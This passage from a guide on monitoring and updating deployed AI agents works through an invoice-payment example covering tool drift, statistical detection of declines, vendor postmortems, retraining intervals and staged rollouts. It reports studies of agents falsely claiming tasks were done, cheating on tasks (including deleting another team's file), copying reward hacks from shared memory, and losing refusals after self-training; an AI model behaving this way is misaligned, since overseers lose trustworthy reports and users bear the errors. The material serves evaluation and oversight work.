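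Sometimes the tool still accepts the same request but interprets it differently. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent two releases of GitHub's MCP server a request to create a code repository, without specifying whether it should be private. Version 1.3 treated the request as one for a public repository, and version 1.4 treated it as one for a private repository. The releases had different descriptions, so a careful deployer could have noticed the change. But Kim and Kang also found releases of another server that behaved differently even though their descriptions were identical.

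*ProbeID* (2026) tested live servers repeatedly and concluded that keeping a tool at the same version does not ensure that it behaves the same way. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records in the public MCP registry and found that none contained the tools' definitions. The deployer therefore needs to save its own copy of each tool's description and regularly repeat a few calls with known answers. For example, the invoice company could look up the price on a purchase order it closed last year, which should never change.

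Agents are also poor at noticing these changes. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), Kraishan put faults into tools and found that agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

After a tool changes, an agent that remembers using the old version can do worse than one with no memory of the tool. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents complete a task such as scheduling a meeting, silently changed one detail of the tool, and then gave them a similar task. In one setting, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, for example that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not whether 1 or 4 is highest. Agents without earlier experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, those with experience of the current version in all of them, and those with experience of the old version in only 23%. Even when the documentation was complete, agents with outdated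 experience failed on most tasks because they copied their earlier request and rarely looked anything up. The tools were small and artificial, so the percentages may not apply to a payment system.

The agents' reports did not reveal the problem. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent ended by saying the task was done. Reading back what the tool had stored was a much better way to detect it. In 94 of the 97 runs where the agent used the outdated form and then read back the result, it corrected the mistake. The invoice company can make the same check outside the agent, with a program that compares the amount, supplier and due date in the payment system with those on the invoice.

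### Setting a baseline

The baseline is the agent's performance when the company approved it. The team should measure this on a random sample of real invoices, using a written definition of a correct result, and calculate a separate figure for each department and type of invoice. It should also record the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and how much the results normally vary from week to week. Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds for action among the gaps in current practice.

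A baseline is an estimate. If the agent handled 95% of 500 invoices correctly, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 94% or 96%. With 5,000 invoices, the margin shrinks to 0.6 points.

The company should keep the original baseline even if it adds a newer one. If it compares each month only with the month before, a fall of 0.3 points will never look alarming, but twelve such falls add up to 3.6 points in a year.

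### What stands in for the right answer

A company often can't tell whether a payment was correct until long after the agent made it. An overpayment might be discovered only when the company and the business it paid compare their books at the end of the year, and a wrong tax code only when an auditor visits. Some errors are never discovered. If the agent wrongly rejects a freelancer's invoice and the freelancer gives up, the company has no record of the mistake. While it lacks this information, the company has to rely on substitute measures of the agent's accuracy.

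Audited samples are the best of these, but reviewers make mistakes and can become less careful. If they overlook one error in five, a true error rate of 5% is measured as 4%. If the true rate then rises to 8% while tired reviewers begin to overlook half of the errors, the measured rate is still 4%. The company can test its reviewers with known errors, as it does its clerks. Reviewers should also decide on the right answer before they see the agent's.

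Reversals are payments that the company later cancels or recovers. They usually reflect real errors, but they often come long after the payment, so recent months look better than they are. By the end of July, the company has had seven months to find mistakes in payments from early January, but only a few weeks for those from early July. A fairer comparison counts only reversals made within a fixed period after each payment, such as 60 days. Reversals also rise when the company checks payments more carefully. For example, a new check for duplicates could increase reversals and make the agent look worse, even though the check makes payments safer.

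Complaints are easy to collect, but the people who complain don't represent all users. One participant in the NIST workshops expected that people would either ignore automatic requests for feedback or answer only when unhappy. Complaints can also rise for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a late bank transfer.

Staff corrections arrive within hours, so they can give an early warning that the agent has become worse. But a fall in corrections can mean either that the agent has improved or that staff have become careless, so the company needs to audit a sample of the agent's work to tell which.

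Repeated test tasks are invoices with known answers that the agent processes again every week. The team can use its regression suite, the fixed set of test tasks it runs before each update. Because the invoices stay the same, a change in the results suggests that the agent or its tools have changed, but the tests miss a decline caused by new kinds of invoices. If the tests run on a separate copy of the payment system, they also miss changes in the live one.

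Random variation affects test tasks too. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 programming tasks to several Claude models, three to five times each, and found that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another. One database function passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that the vendor had changed something without announcing it, but with so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance. They also found that results stayed stable from one model to the next on tasks involving databases and logins, but varied on tasks requiring a strict output format. An overall average could have hidden this difference, so a company should report results for each type of task.

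### How many invoices the company must check

Suppose the company compares a sample from before a suspected decline with one from after it. It uses a test at the 5% level, which means that if accuracy hasn't changed, the test will wrongly indicate a change 5% of the time. It also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 92% if there is one. The number of invoices it needs in each period is approximately:

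n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 0.92. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.842 to 80% power. The result is about 1,060 invoices in each period. A company that already has a firm baseline from many thousands of invoices needs only about 480 new ones. The table shows how long the reviews take at 50 a week.

| Fall in accuracy | Invoices in each of two periods | Weeks for each period | Invoices against a firm baseline | Weeks |
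|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 94% | 8,160 | 163 | 3,930 | 79 |
| 95% to 92% | 1,060 | 21 | 480 | 10 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 | 9 | 185 | 4 |

The size of the fall matters so much because the formula squares it. A fall one third as large needs roughly eight times as many invoices. A company that reviews 50 invoices a week is therefore unlikely to notice a one-point fall within a year.

At 20,000 invoices a month, taking ten weeks to detect a fall of three points means about 1,400 additional mishandled invoices. If the company has a reason to suspect a problem, such as a new model version, it would do better to review 480 invoices in one week than to spread them over ten. A result that is not statistically significant after four weeks and 200 reviews is quite compatible with a real fall to 92%, so the company should not treat it as a sign that the agent is performing as well as before.

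### False alarms across 200 agents

Testing many agents repeatedly can produce many false alarms. If a company tests each of its 200 agents every week at the 5% significance level, it will get about 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a week even if none of the agents has changed. Over a year, an unchanged agent has about a 93% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

A stricter test, with a significance level of 0.025%, would reduce false alarms across the 200 agents to one every 20 weeks. But the company would then need about 1,170 invoices to detect a fall to 92% against a firm baseline, and collecting them would take 23 weeks instead of ten.

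Control charts are a better tool for continuous checks. Factories have long used them to detect when a machine starts producing more faulty parts. The simplest kind plots the number of errors each week and raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit, usually three standard deviations above the average. At 95% accuracy, a weekly sample of 50 invoices contains 2.5 errors on average, and 8 or more would trigger an alarm. This would happen about once in six years for an unchanged agent, so 200 such agents would cause roughly two false alarms every three weeks. If accuracy suddenly fell to 80%, the chart would raise an alarm in the first week about four times out of five. But a fall to 92% would take 23 weeks on average to detect, because the chart doesn't combine results from different weeks.

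A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive weeks. Each week, the team subtracts 3 from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which cannot go below zero. The 3 lies between the 2.5 errors the team expects at 95% accuracy and the 4 it expects at 92%. After weeks with 4, 5, 3 and 6 errors, the total would be 1, 3, 3 and 6, although none of those weeks would have set off the simpler chart's alarm. If the CUSUM alarm is set at 10, false alarms are slightly rarer than on the simpler chart, and the average time to detect a fall to 92% drops from 23 weeks to about ten.

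Both charts assume that errors are independent. If one large supplier redesigns its invoice and the agent misreads all 30 copies that month, the errors will cluster and cause more alarms. Such an alarm is still useful, but a single supplier may have caused it.

A sequential test suits a specific question, such as whether last Tuesday's update made the agent worse. It lets the team look at the evidence after every invoice. With an ordinary test, checking ten times as the data comes in and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the team starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 1.6 for each wrong invoice (0.08/0.05) and by 0.968 for each correct one (0.92/0.95). The team concludes that accuracy has fallen if the score rises above 16, and that it hasn't if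 the score drops below 0.21.

If accuracy really has fallen to 92%, this takes about 240 invoices on average. A fixed test that looks only for falls would need about 380. An unlucky run can take much longer, so the team should decide in advance when to stop.

### Documented declines at AI vendors

Vendors have far more data than any deployer, but they have also been slow to find some declines. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes made in March and April 2026 to the programming agent Claude Code and related products.

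| Vendor | What changed | Reported size | From start to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September (30 days) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A faulty setting put stray characters and errors into some answers | Not given | 25 August to 2 September (8 days) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A software fault disrupted the choice of the next token | Not given | Late August to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |
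| OpenAI, 2025 | An update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger | Not given | 25 April to 28 April, when the rollback began (3 days) |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Code reasoned less by default | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Not given | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) |
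| Anthropic, 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of answers | A 3% drop on one evaluation | 16 April to 20 April (4 days) |

In the 2025 case, users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault appeared. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from single mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

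The sample-size formula helps explain the delay. Even if all of the 0.8% of requests that were misdirected had failed, a baseline accuracy of 95% would have fallen only to about 94.2%. Detecting that drop takes roughly 14,000 cases in each of two periods, and at 50 reviews a week each period would last more than five years. The fault also affected users unevenly. Someone whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so a few users had a much worse experience than the average suggests. For the same reason, a deployer should look at results for each department and supplier.

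A deployer couldn't have relied on the vendor for prompt notice. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's public notice giving the dates of the Sonnet 4 fault, five weeks after the fault began and five days after the main fix.

OpenAI found its problem faster, even though its standard tests had not detected it and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. It later concluded that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The invoice company could make a similar mistake if it judged its agent by supplier satisfaction, since suppliers are unlikely to mind an agent that pays too readily.

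The 2026 case shows how several small changes can look like one vague decline. Each change affected different users at different times, and neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. Several weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with the instruction to write shorter answers. Anthropic discovered the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions one at a time. It had deliberately reduced the reasoning, trading quality for speed, and reversed that change after users objected. Companies that called the models directly were not affected, so a deployer has to know which product its agent uses.

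In an earlier example, now mainly of historical interest, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023 that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June. Chishti and colleagues cite this as a change in behaviour without a new version, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study explicitly compared different versions.

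Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes that vendors had not announced. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers. They recorded the model's probabilities for possible next tokens rather than the text of its answer, and compared the averages from 24 requests with those from the previous 24. At the 5% level, hourly tests of 189 services would produce more than 200 false alarms a day, so they counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms.

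They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, and none at OpenAI. Two of the providers they contacted would not give details and two did not reply, so the causes are unconfirmed. The method costs about 14 cents a year for each service, but only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors' models, returned the necessary probabilities. It detects improvements as readily as declines, so if the invoice company used it, an alarm would be a good reason to run the test invoices that same day to see whether the agent's work had suffered.

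## When should an agent be retrained or otherwise updated?

A company should update an agent when the update is likely to save more than it costs, including the cost of any new mistakes. Retraining changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by training it on new data. It is only one kind of update, and rarely the first to try. If the invoice agent breaks a new rule about freight charges, adding a sentence to its instructions may fix the problem in an afternoon.

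### Six kinds of update

The table lists what the company can change, roughly from the cheapest update to the most drastic.

| What changes | Example for the invoice agent | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Add "send every freight charge to a clerk" | Restore the old text |
| Reference data | Load current exchange rates | Restore the old table |
| Memory | Delete an outdated note about a supplier | Restore a saved copy |
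| Tools | Correct the database connection so that prices include tax again | Reinstall the old connection, if the database still supports it |
| Model version | Move to the vendor's next model | Switch back, unless the vendor has retired the old model |
| Weights | Train the model on 5,000 corrected invoices | Return to the earlier weights, if the vendor still runs them |

Quick and easy updates can still be risky. An administrator can raise the agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $50,000 in a minute, which increases the largest possible wrong payment tenfold. A small edit to the instructions can also have wide effects, as Anthropic found when a limit on the length of answers made Claude Code worse at programming.

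The cause of a decline should determine the kind of update. Retraining can't repair an exchange-rate table that stopped updating in March, and a model trained on payments from that period might learn the wrong rates. Retraining makes most sense when the agent keeps making the same kind of mistake despite clear instructions and correct data, and the company has many correct examples to train on. It might help with the foreign subsidiaries' invoices if the agent still misreads their layouts after several rewrites of its instructions.

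### What production teams do

Most teams do not retrain the models their agents use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews, held between April and November 2025, with 20 teams whose agents were in live use or pilots. Fourteen used models as the vendor supplied them. Five used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of correct answers. Three of those five fine-tuned only for some clients, and four combined fine-tuned models with unmodified ones. One team used models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

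The teams said that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take a lot of work, which they have to repeat when the underlying model changes. Two said existing models already met their needs. Speed was one reason to train a model anyway. Three of the four teams that needed answers within a strict time limit had changed their model's weights.

Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in live use or pilots. Of those who answered a question about their agents' instructions, 79% wrote them by hand, sometimes with a model's help, and 9% used software that optimises them automatically. The study did not count how often teams update each part of their agents. Many participants came from the researchers' own networks, so the exact shares may not hold across industry.

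### When the vendor sets the date

Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, which only the vendor can run. A company using a closed model can retrain it only if the vendor offers that service, and cannot keep using it after the vendor retires it. Its update schedule therefore consists mostly of re-testing agents and moving them to a newer model before the old one is retired.

Vendors often offer both a dated version of a model and a general name that always points to the newest version. If the company uses the general name, its invoice agent could switch to a different model overnight. The dated version gives the company more control, but the vendor can still introduce faults in how it runs the model, as Anthropic did in August 2025.

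Suppose the vendor gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the invoice agent's model. The team needs a week to test the successor, two weeks to adapt the instructions and test again, two weeks to try it on a small share of invoices and two weeks to extend it to the rest. This takes 49 days and leaves 11 for problems. If 120 of the company's 200 agents use the same model, the company has to migrate an average of two agents a day. It would do better to start testing the successor when the vendor releases it, without waiting for the retirement notice.

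A newer model can also be a worse fit for a particular agent. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues ran older models alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break its agent's workflow. Once the vendor stops offering the old model, a company whose migration has failed needs another fallback, such as an already tested model from a second vendor or clerks who can process invoices by hand.

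When a vendor retires a model, a company that has retrained it loses more than other customers do, because the new weights usually disappear too. The company can keep the corrected invoices it used for training, so it should store them carefully and in a form that any model can use.

### Calendar or trigger

Updating an agent on a fixed schedule works best when its performance declines slowly and the decline is hard to measure. For example, clerks may have to recheck invoices for more than a year to prove a one-point fall in accuracy, and waiting for that proof would delay the update far too long. A fixed schedule also makes it easier to reserve money and staff.

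Updating an agent in response to a trigger works best when changes are sudden and irregular, and the company can see them quickly. The team avoids unnecessary updates if suppliers and tools stay the same for six months, and it can respond at once if a tool breaks, without waiting for the next scheduled update. In a simulation in the paper *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), retraining in response to errors gave a better trade-off between cost and accuracy than retraining at regular intervals. The simulated system could measure its own error, which a company cannot do if it discovers overpayments a year later.

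A retirement notice, a new tax rule, a new release of the purchase-order database or the addition of a department can prompt a test the same day, without any statistical evidence. It makes sense for most deployers to test on a schedule and update when a test or a known event gives a reason. A company that trains its own weights may also need to retrain on a schedule, and it can estimate a good interval from its costs.

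### The cheapest interval between retrainings

Suppose each retraining costs *C* dollars, including the preparation of data and the tests. Immediately afterwards, the agent causes no avoidable loss. The daily loss then grows by *a* dollars each day, so on day *t* it is *a* × *t*. Over an interval of *T* days, the losses add up to about *aT*²/2, the area of a triangle with base *T* and height *aT*. Dividing both costs by *T* gives the average cost per day:

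average daily cost = C/T + aT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, so C/T = aT/2, and therefore:

T = √(2C/a)

With *C* = $20,000 and *a* = $10, the cheapest interval is √4,000, or about 63 days. If a mishandled invoice costs $25 to fix, growth of $10 a day would mean that the invoice agent mishandles 0.4 more invoices each day than the day before. After 63 days, it would mishandle about 25 more a day than just after retraining, or nearly 4% of its work.

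| Days between retrainings | Retraining cost per day | Average loss per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $667 | $150 | $817 |
| 63 | $317 | $315 | $632 |
| 90 | $222 | $450 | $672 |
| 180 | $111 | $900 | $1,011 |
| 365 | $55 | $1,825 | $1,880 |

Rough estimates are enough to use the formula. Retraining every 90 days costs only 6% more than retraining every 63. If the loss actually grew by $20 a day, the best interval would be 45 days, but retraining every 63 would also cost only 6% more.

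The formula fails for sudden changes because it assumes the loss grows steadily. Suppose that ten days after retraining, the purchase-order database starts omitting tax, and the extra work costs $500 a day. If the company waits for the next scheduled retraining, it will lose $26,500 over 53 days and then spend $20,000 on a retraining that doesn't fix the database.

The same reasoning can still show how often to test for sudden faults. Suppose a test costs $200 and always finds the fault, and a fault that costs $500 a day appears once every 100 days on average. If the company tests every *T* days, a fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 days on average, so the expected loss is 500/100 × *T*/2, or 5*T*/2 dollars a day. With *C* = $200 and *a* = $5, the formula gives about nine days. The company could reasonably test its agent every week but retrain it only every two months.

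The formula also assumes that retraining restores the baseline. Suppose it removes only a fraction *f* of the loss that has built up. The remainder carries over into the next interval, and after several rounds the best interval settles at:

T = √(C / (a(1/f − 1/2)))

If *f* is 1, this is the original formula. If *f* is one half, the interval shrinks to 37 days and the average cost rises from $632 to $1,095 a day. The company would be retraining more often and still getting worse results, so it should look for a better remedy. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (2023), a paper on monitoring AI in health services, similarly recommends that engineers consider a different kind of model, as well as retraining the old one, after the data has changed.

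### What studies of retraining frequency found

Some research on when to update models focuses on the costs of retraining and of keeping an outdated model. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, developed CARA, a method that weighs one against the other. One version of CARA uses past data to choose a fixed interval between retrainings. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compared three versions of CARA with drift detectors and with their own method, which forecasts how well the current model and possible replacements will perform and retrains if doing so would lower a cautious estimate of the total cost.

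They used seven datasets, five real and two artificial, with tasks such as predicting flight delays and identifying animals in photographs. The forecasting method had the lowest cost on six of them and beat the fixed interval on all seven, by 2% to 19%. The results for one task, predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall, show how much the best choice depends on the cost of retraining. The cost in the table combines retraining and errors, so lower is better.

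| Method | Retrainings when cheap | Cost when cheap | Retrainings when expensive | Cost when expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| Drift detector | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA with a threshold | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Forecast | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

When retraining was expensive, the fixed interval and the drift detector both cost more than CARA, which never retrained. The detector retrained equally often at both retraining costs because it responds only to changes in the data, not to cost. A drift alarm is therefore a reason for a company to investigate, but deciding whether to retrain requires a separate estimate of what retraining would save.

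Regol and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the number of retrainings that can be worthwhile:

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α/L)

Here *T* is the number of periods ahead, and *L* is the most that one more period of recent data can change the error rate. *α* is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in one period wrong. Suppose the vendor will retire the invoice agent's model in six months and retraining would cost $200,000. If each mishandled invoice costs $25, mishandling all 20,000 in a month would cost $500,000, so *α* is 0.4. If another month of data changes the error rate by at most one percentage point, the limit is 6 − √(0.4/0.01), or about −0.3. A limit below 1 means the company shouldn't retrain.

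These experiments used models that sort cases into categories, and the researchers knew the right answers at each step. An AI agent takes many actions in a row, its results vary from run to run, and the right answers may not be known until months later. The general lesson about cost probably applies to agents too, but the savings may be larger or smaller.

### A safe update, step by step

Suppose the invoice agent has started to pay credit notes as if they were bills. The team first reads traces and replays old cases to find the cause. It discovers that three large suppliers now send credit notes in the same layout as their bills, and that the agent's instructions contain little about the difference. The team rewrites only that part of the instructions, because if it also changed the model, it would not know which change had caused any new problem.

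The team then collects 120 credit notes and similar-looking bills as examples, and two clerks independently decide how the agent should handle each one. The engineers use half of the examples while writing the new instructions and keep the other half for the test. If they used the same examples for both, good results might only mean that the instructions fit those examples. Pan and colleagues describe several companies that similarly start with a set of questions and correct answers, collect real interactions and expand the set with expert review. But 15 of the 20 teams in their study had no such set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons in live use.

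Next, the team runs the regression suite several times on both the old and new versions. Average accuracy can rise even when the new version makes serious new mistakes. Suppose that in 500 test invoices, the new version corrects 31 of the old version's mistakes and makes 24 new ones. Accuracy rises by 1.4 percentage points, but if 15 of the new mistakes are payments to the wrong supplier, the company shouldn't release the new version.

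Chishti and colleagues therefore recommend a separate threshold for each category of risk. An update that misses any threshold stops until someone reviews it. Their example is an assistant that writes code, and the last column below adapts that example to invoices.

| Category | Threshold for the code assistant | Possible equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complex tasks | More than 95% pass, plus certain mandatory tests | More than 95% of invoices handled correctly, and every known duplicate stopped |
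| Output format | 100% correct | Every payment request in the format that the payment system accepts |
| Security | No violations | No payment to a changed bank account without a clerk's consent |

The strict format threshold addresses a problem seen in a small trial, where one Claude model wrapped the requested output in extra data and another wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. A payment system might similarly reject a correct payment because its format is wrong.

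Chishti and colleagues chose their own test thresholds by intuition and say that nobody yet has a principled way to set them. Thresholds are hard to set partly because chance affects test results. A version that produces the wrong format in 1% of cases would still pass 100 format tests more than a third of the time. A version whose true accuracy is exactly 95% would miss a threshold of "more than 95%" about half the time. The team can reduce this problem by running more tests and setting the threshold somewhat below the accuracy it expects, while still allowing none of the most serious errors.

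If the new version passes, the team releases it for 5% of invoices, about 1,000 a month, and clerks check each result before the company pays. In two weeks the team gets about 480 invoices, enough to have a good chance of noticing a three-point fall in accuracy. The team should assign whole suppliers to the trial at random. If it assigned single invoices, two copies of the same bill could go to different versions, and neither might detect the duplicate.

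The team compares the new version with the old one over the same two weeks, since a busy month-end could make either look worse. It should decide before the trial what results would justify a wider release. For example, it might let the new version handle 25% of invoices if accuracy is within one point of the old version and no credit note has led to a payment. It might then raise the share to 100% after another two weeks. The team would return to the old version after a single payment to the wrong bank account.

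A rollback restores the agent's previous version but doesn't recover payments the agent has already made. The new version may also have written notes to the agent's memory that the old version could continue to act on. The team therefore saves a copy of the memory before the release and restores it during a rollback. If the update succeeds, the team records a new baseline alongside the original and reviews the related risks.

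### What a change of model can bring

A model can do better on the company's invoices and still behave worse in ways that the regression suite doesn't measure. Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by taking shortcuts that appear to meet the goal without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and did so by deleting a file another team was using.

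The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, with several runs of each. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged across the scenarios.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
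| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A company that moved from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would get a model that cheated less than a third as often in these tests. One that replaced GPT-6.2 Sol with Gemini 3.8 Flash would see the cheating rate rise from about one run in 90 to more than six in ten. Models from the same vendor can also differ widely, so a company can't assume a cheaper model from its current vendor will behave like the one it approved.

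Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Faisal reports that the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios also give agents an opportunity to cheat, which most invoices don't, so the 62.8% rate doesn't predict how often the invoice agent will cheat in its ordinary work. A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that a model is safer in every respect. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a document such as an invoice. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

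The invoice company can add similar temptations to its own tests. It could ask the agent to clear a backlog that includes a $7,000 bill, and check whether the agent sends the bill to a clerk or splits it into two payments of $3,500. If the new model splits the bill even once in 50 runs, the company should find out why before letting the model make real payments.

### How updates create new risks

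An agent's past work is convenient training data, but it contains the agent's mistakes. Suppose the company collects 20,000 paid invoices, of which the agent handled 5% wrongly. Even if clerks recheck all of them and catch four errors in five, 200 wrong examples remain. In practice, clerks see only the small share that the agent sends them, and the rest are assumed correct because nobody has complained. If most of the hidden errors are of one kind, such as paying pro forma invoices, retraining will teach the model to make that mistake more consistently.

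The tests may miss this if their "correct" answers come from the same records. The company should train only on invoices whose answers clerks have confirmed, and build the regression suite separately. The training data also needs enough examples in which the right action was to stop or ask a person, because a model trained only on successful payments may not learn that not paying is sometimes correct.

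Retraining can also weaken safety behaviour unrelated to the new task. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves, and all of them became less safe. In a longer run, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps, which is another reason to keep the original baseline. In another experiment, an agent that operates computers refused harmful instructions and avoided fake websites before training, but carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites afterwards.

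Most of these models were small by current standards, and their training data was not checked as carefully as a deployer's ideally would be. Still, the results show that a regression suite needs safety tests even when the update is not about safety. After the invoice company retrains its agent on foreign tax rules, it should check again that the agent refuses to pay an unknown account and ignores instructions hidden in an invoice.

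An agent can change in a similar way through memory, without any training. Shao and colleagues had a programming agent work through a set of software problems three times and save the strategies it learned. Nothing in this work was an attack, and the agent's weights stayed the same. With the saved memories, the agent's refusal rate for requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

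They also found that agents could learn bad habits from past success. In one example, a customer-service agent had saved records in which refunds led to good ratings, and it began to offer refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. Across 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, the leading models then available repeated what had worked before, at the expense of users or the business, more than 60% of the time. The researchers wrote the memories for these cases themselves, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in real use. The invoice agent might learn from its notes that suppliers stop complaining when it pays at once, and start to pay doubtful bills.

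Agents that extend their own tools pose a further risk. In the same study, agents built on leading models created and reused tools with possible security weaknesses in more than 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) later tested how agents change as they expand their memory and tools.

Labelling a bad example as wrong may not make it harmless. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models in which agents could see a shared record of earlier work. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen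 no earlier work.

The invoice company should therefore move bad examples from the agent's memory to a separate file for investigators. It can also give notes an expiry date and require a clerk's approval for any note that affects payments. It can run the regression suite with a copy of the live memory, because a test with an empty memory doesn't show how the agent behaves with the notes it has since accumulated.

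### Approving future updates in advance

If every update needed a full new approval, a company with 200 agents would either fall behind or stop asking for approval. American regulation of medical devices offers a way to avoid this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can also ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. As long as it follows the authorised plan, it can then make the changes described there without a new application for each one.

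The FDA's guidance for devices with AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications, which should be specific and few enough to test. For software that detects tumours in scans, one might be to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner.
- A modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, measure the result against set criteria and release the update.
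- An impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes might affect one another and how the protocol will control the risks.

The manufacturer can't use the plan to release retrained software that doesn't meet the criteria or to give the device a new purpose.

The invoice company isn't subject to these rules, but it can use the same approach for its own approvals. EU law also treats changes that a provider planned in advance differently when it defines a substantial modification. For the invoice agent, a plan might look like this:

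| Update | Go ahead under the plan if | Ask for a new approval if |
|---|---|---|
| New exchange rates | The table comes from the usual source and passes an automatic check | The company changes the source |
| New wording in the instructions | All risk categories meet their thresholds | The wording changes which invoices go to a clerk |
| New version of the vendor's model | It also passes the safety tests and a two-week trial on 5% of invoices | Any threshold fails, or the company changes vendor |
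| Retraining on new invoices | Clerks have confirmed the answers, and the new weights pass the same tests and trial | The invoices come from a department that the agent doesn't yet serve |
| Higher payment limit | Never | Always |

Advance approval is riskier for a vendor's model than for a manufacturer's own retraining, because the deployer doesn't know what the vendor has changed. The company could limit the plan to one new model version or six months, then review how the updates went. If two versions in a row pass the tests but cause problems in live use, the company should suspend the plan until it has strengthened the tests.

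## How is the risk register kept current?

A company keeps its risk register current by reopening an entry whenever something happens that could change the risk, and by replacing old estimates with figures from monitoring. Scheduled reviews alone are too slow. The invoice company changes its agents' instructions, tools and models every few weeks, so if it checked the register only once a year, the entries would soon describe agents it no longer runs.

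### What an entry holds

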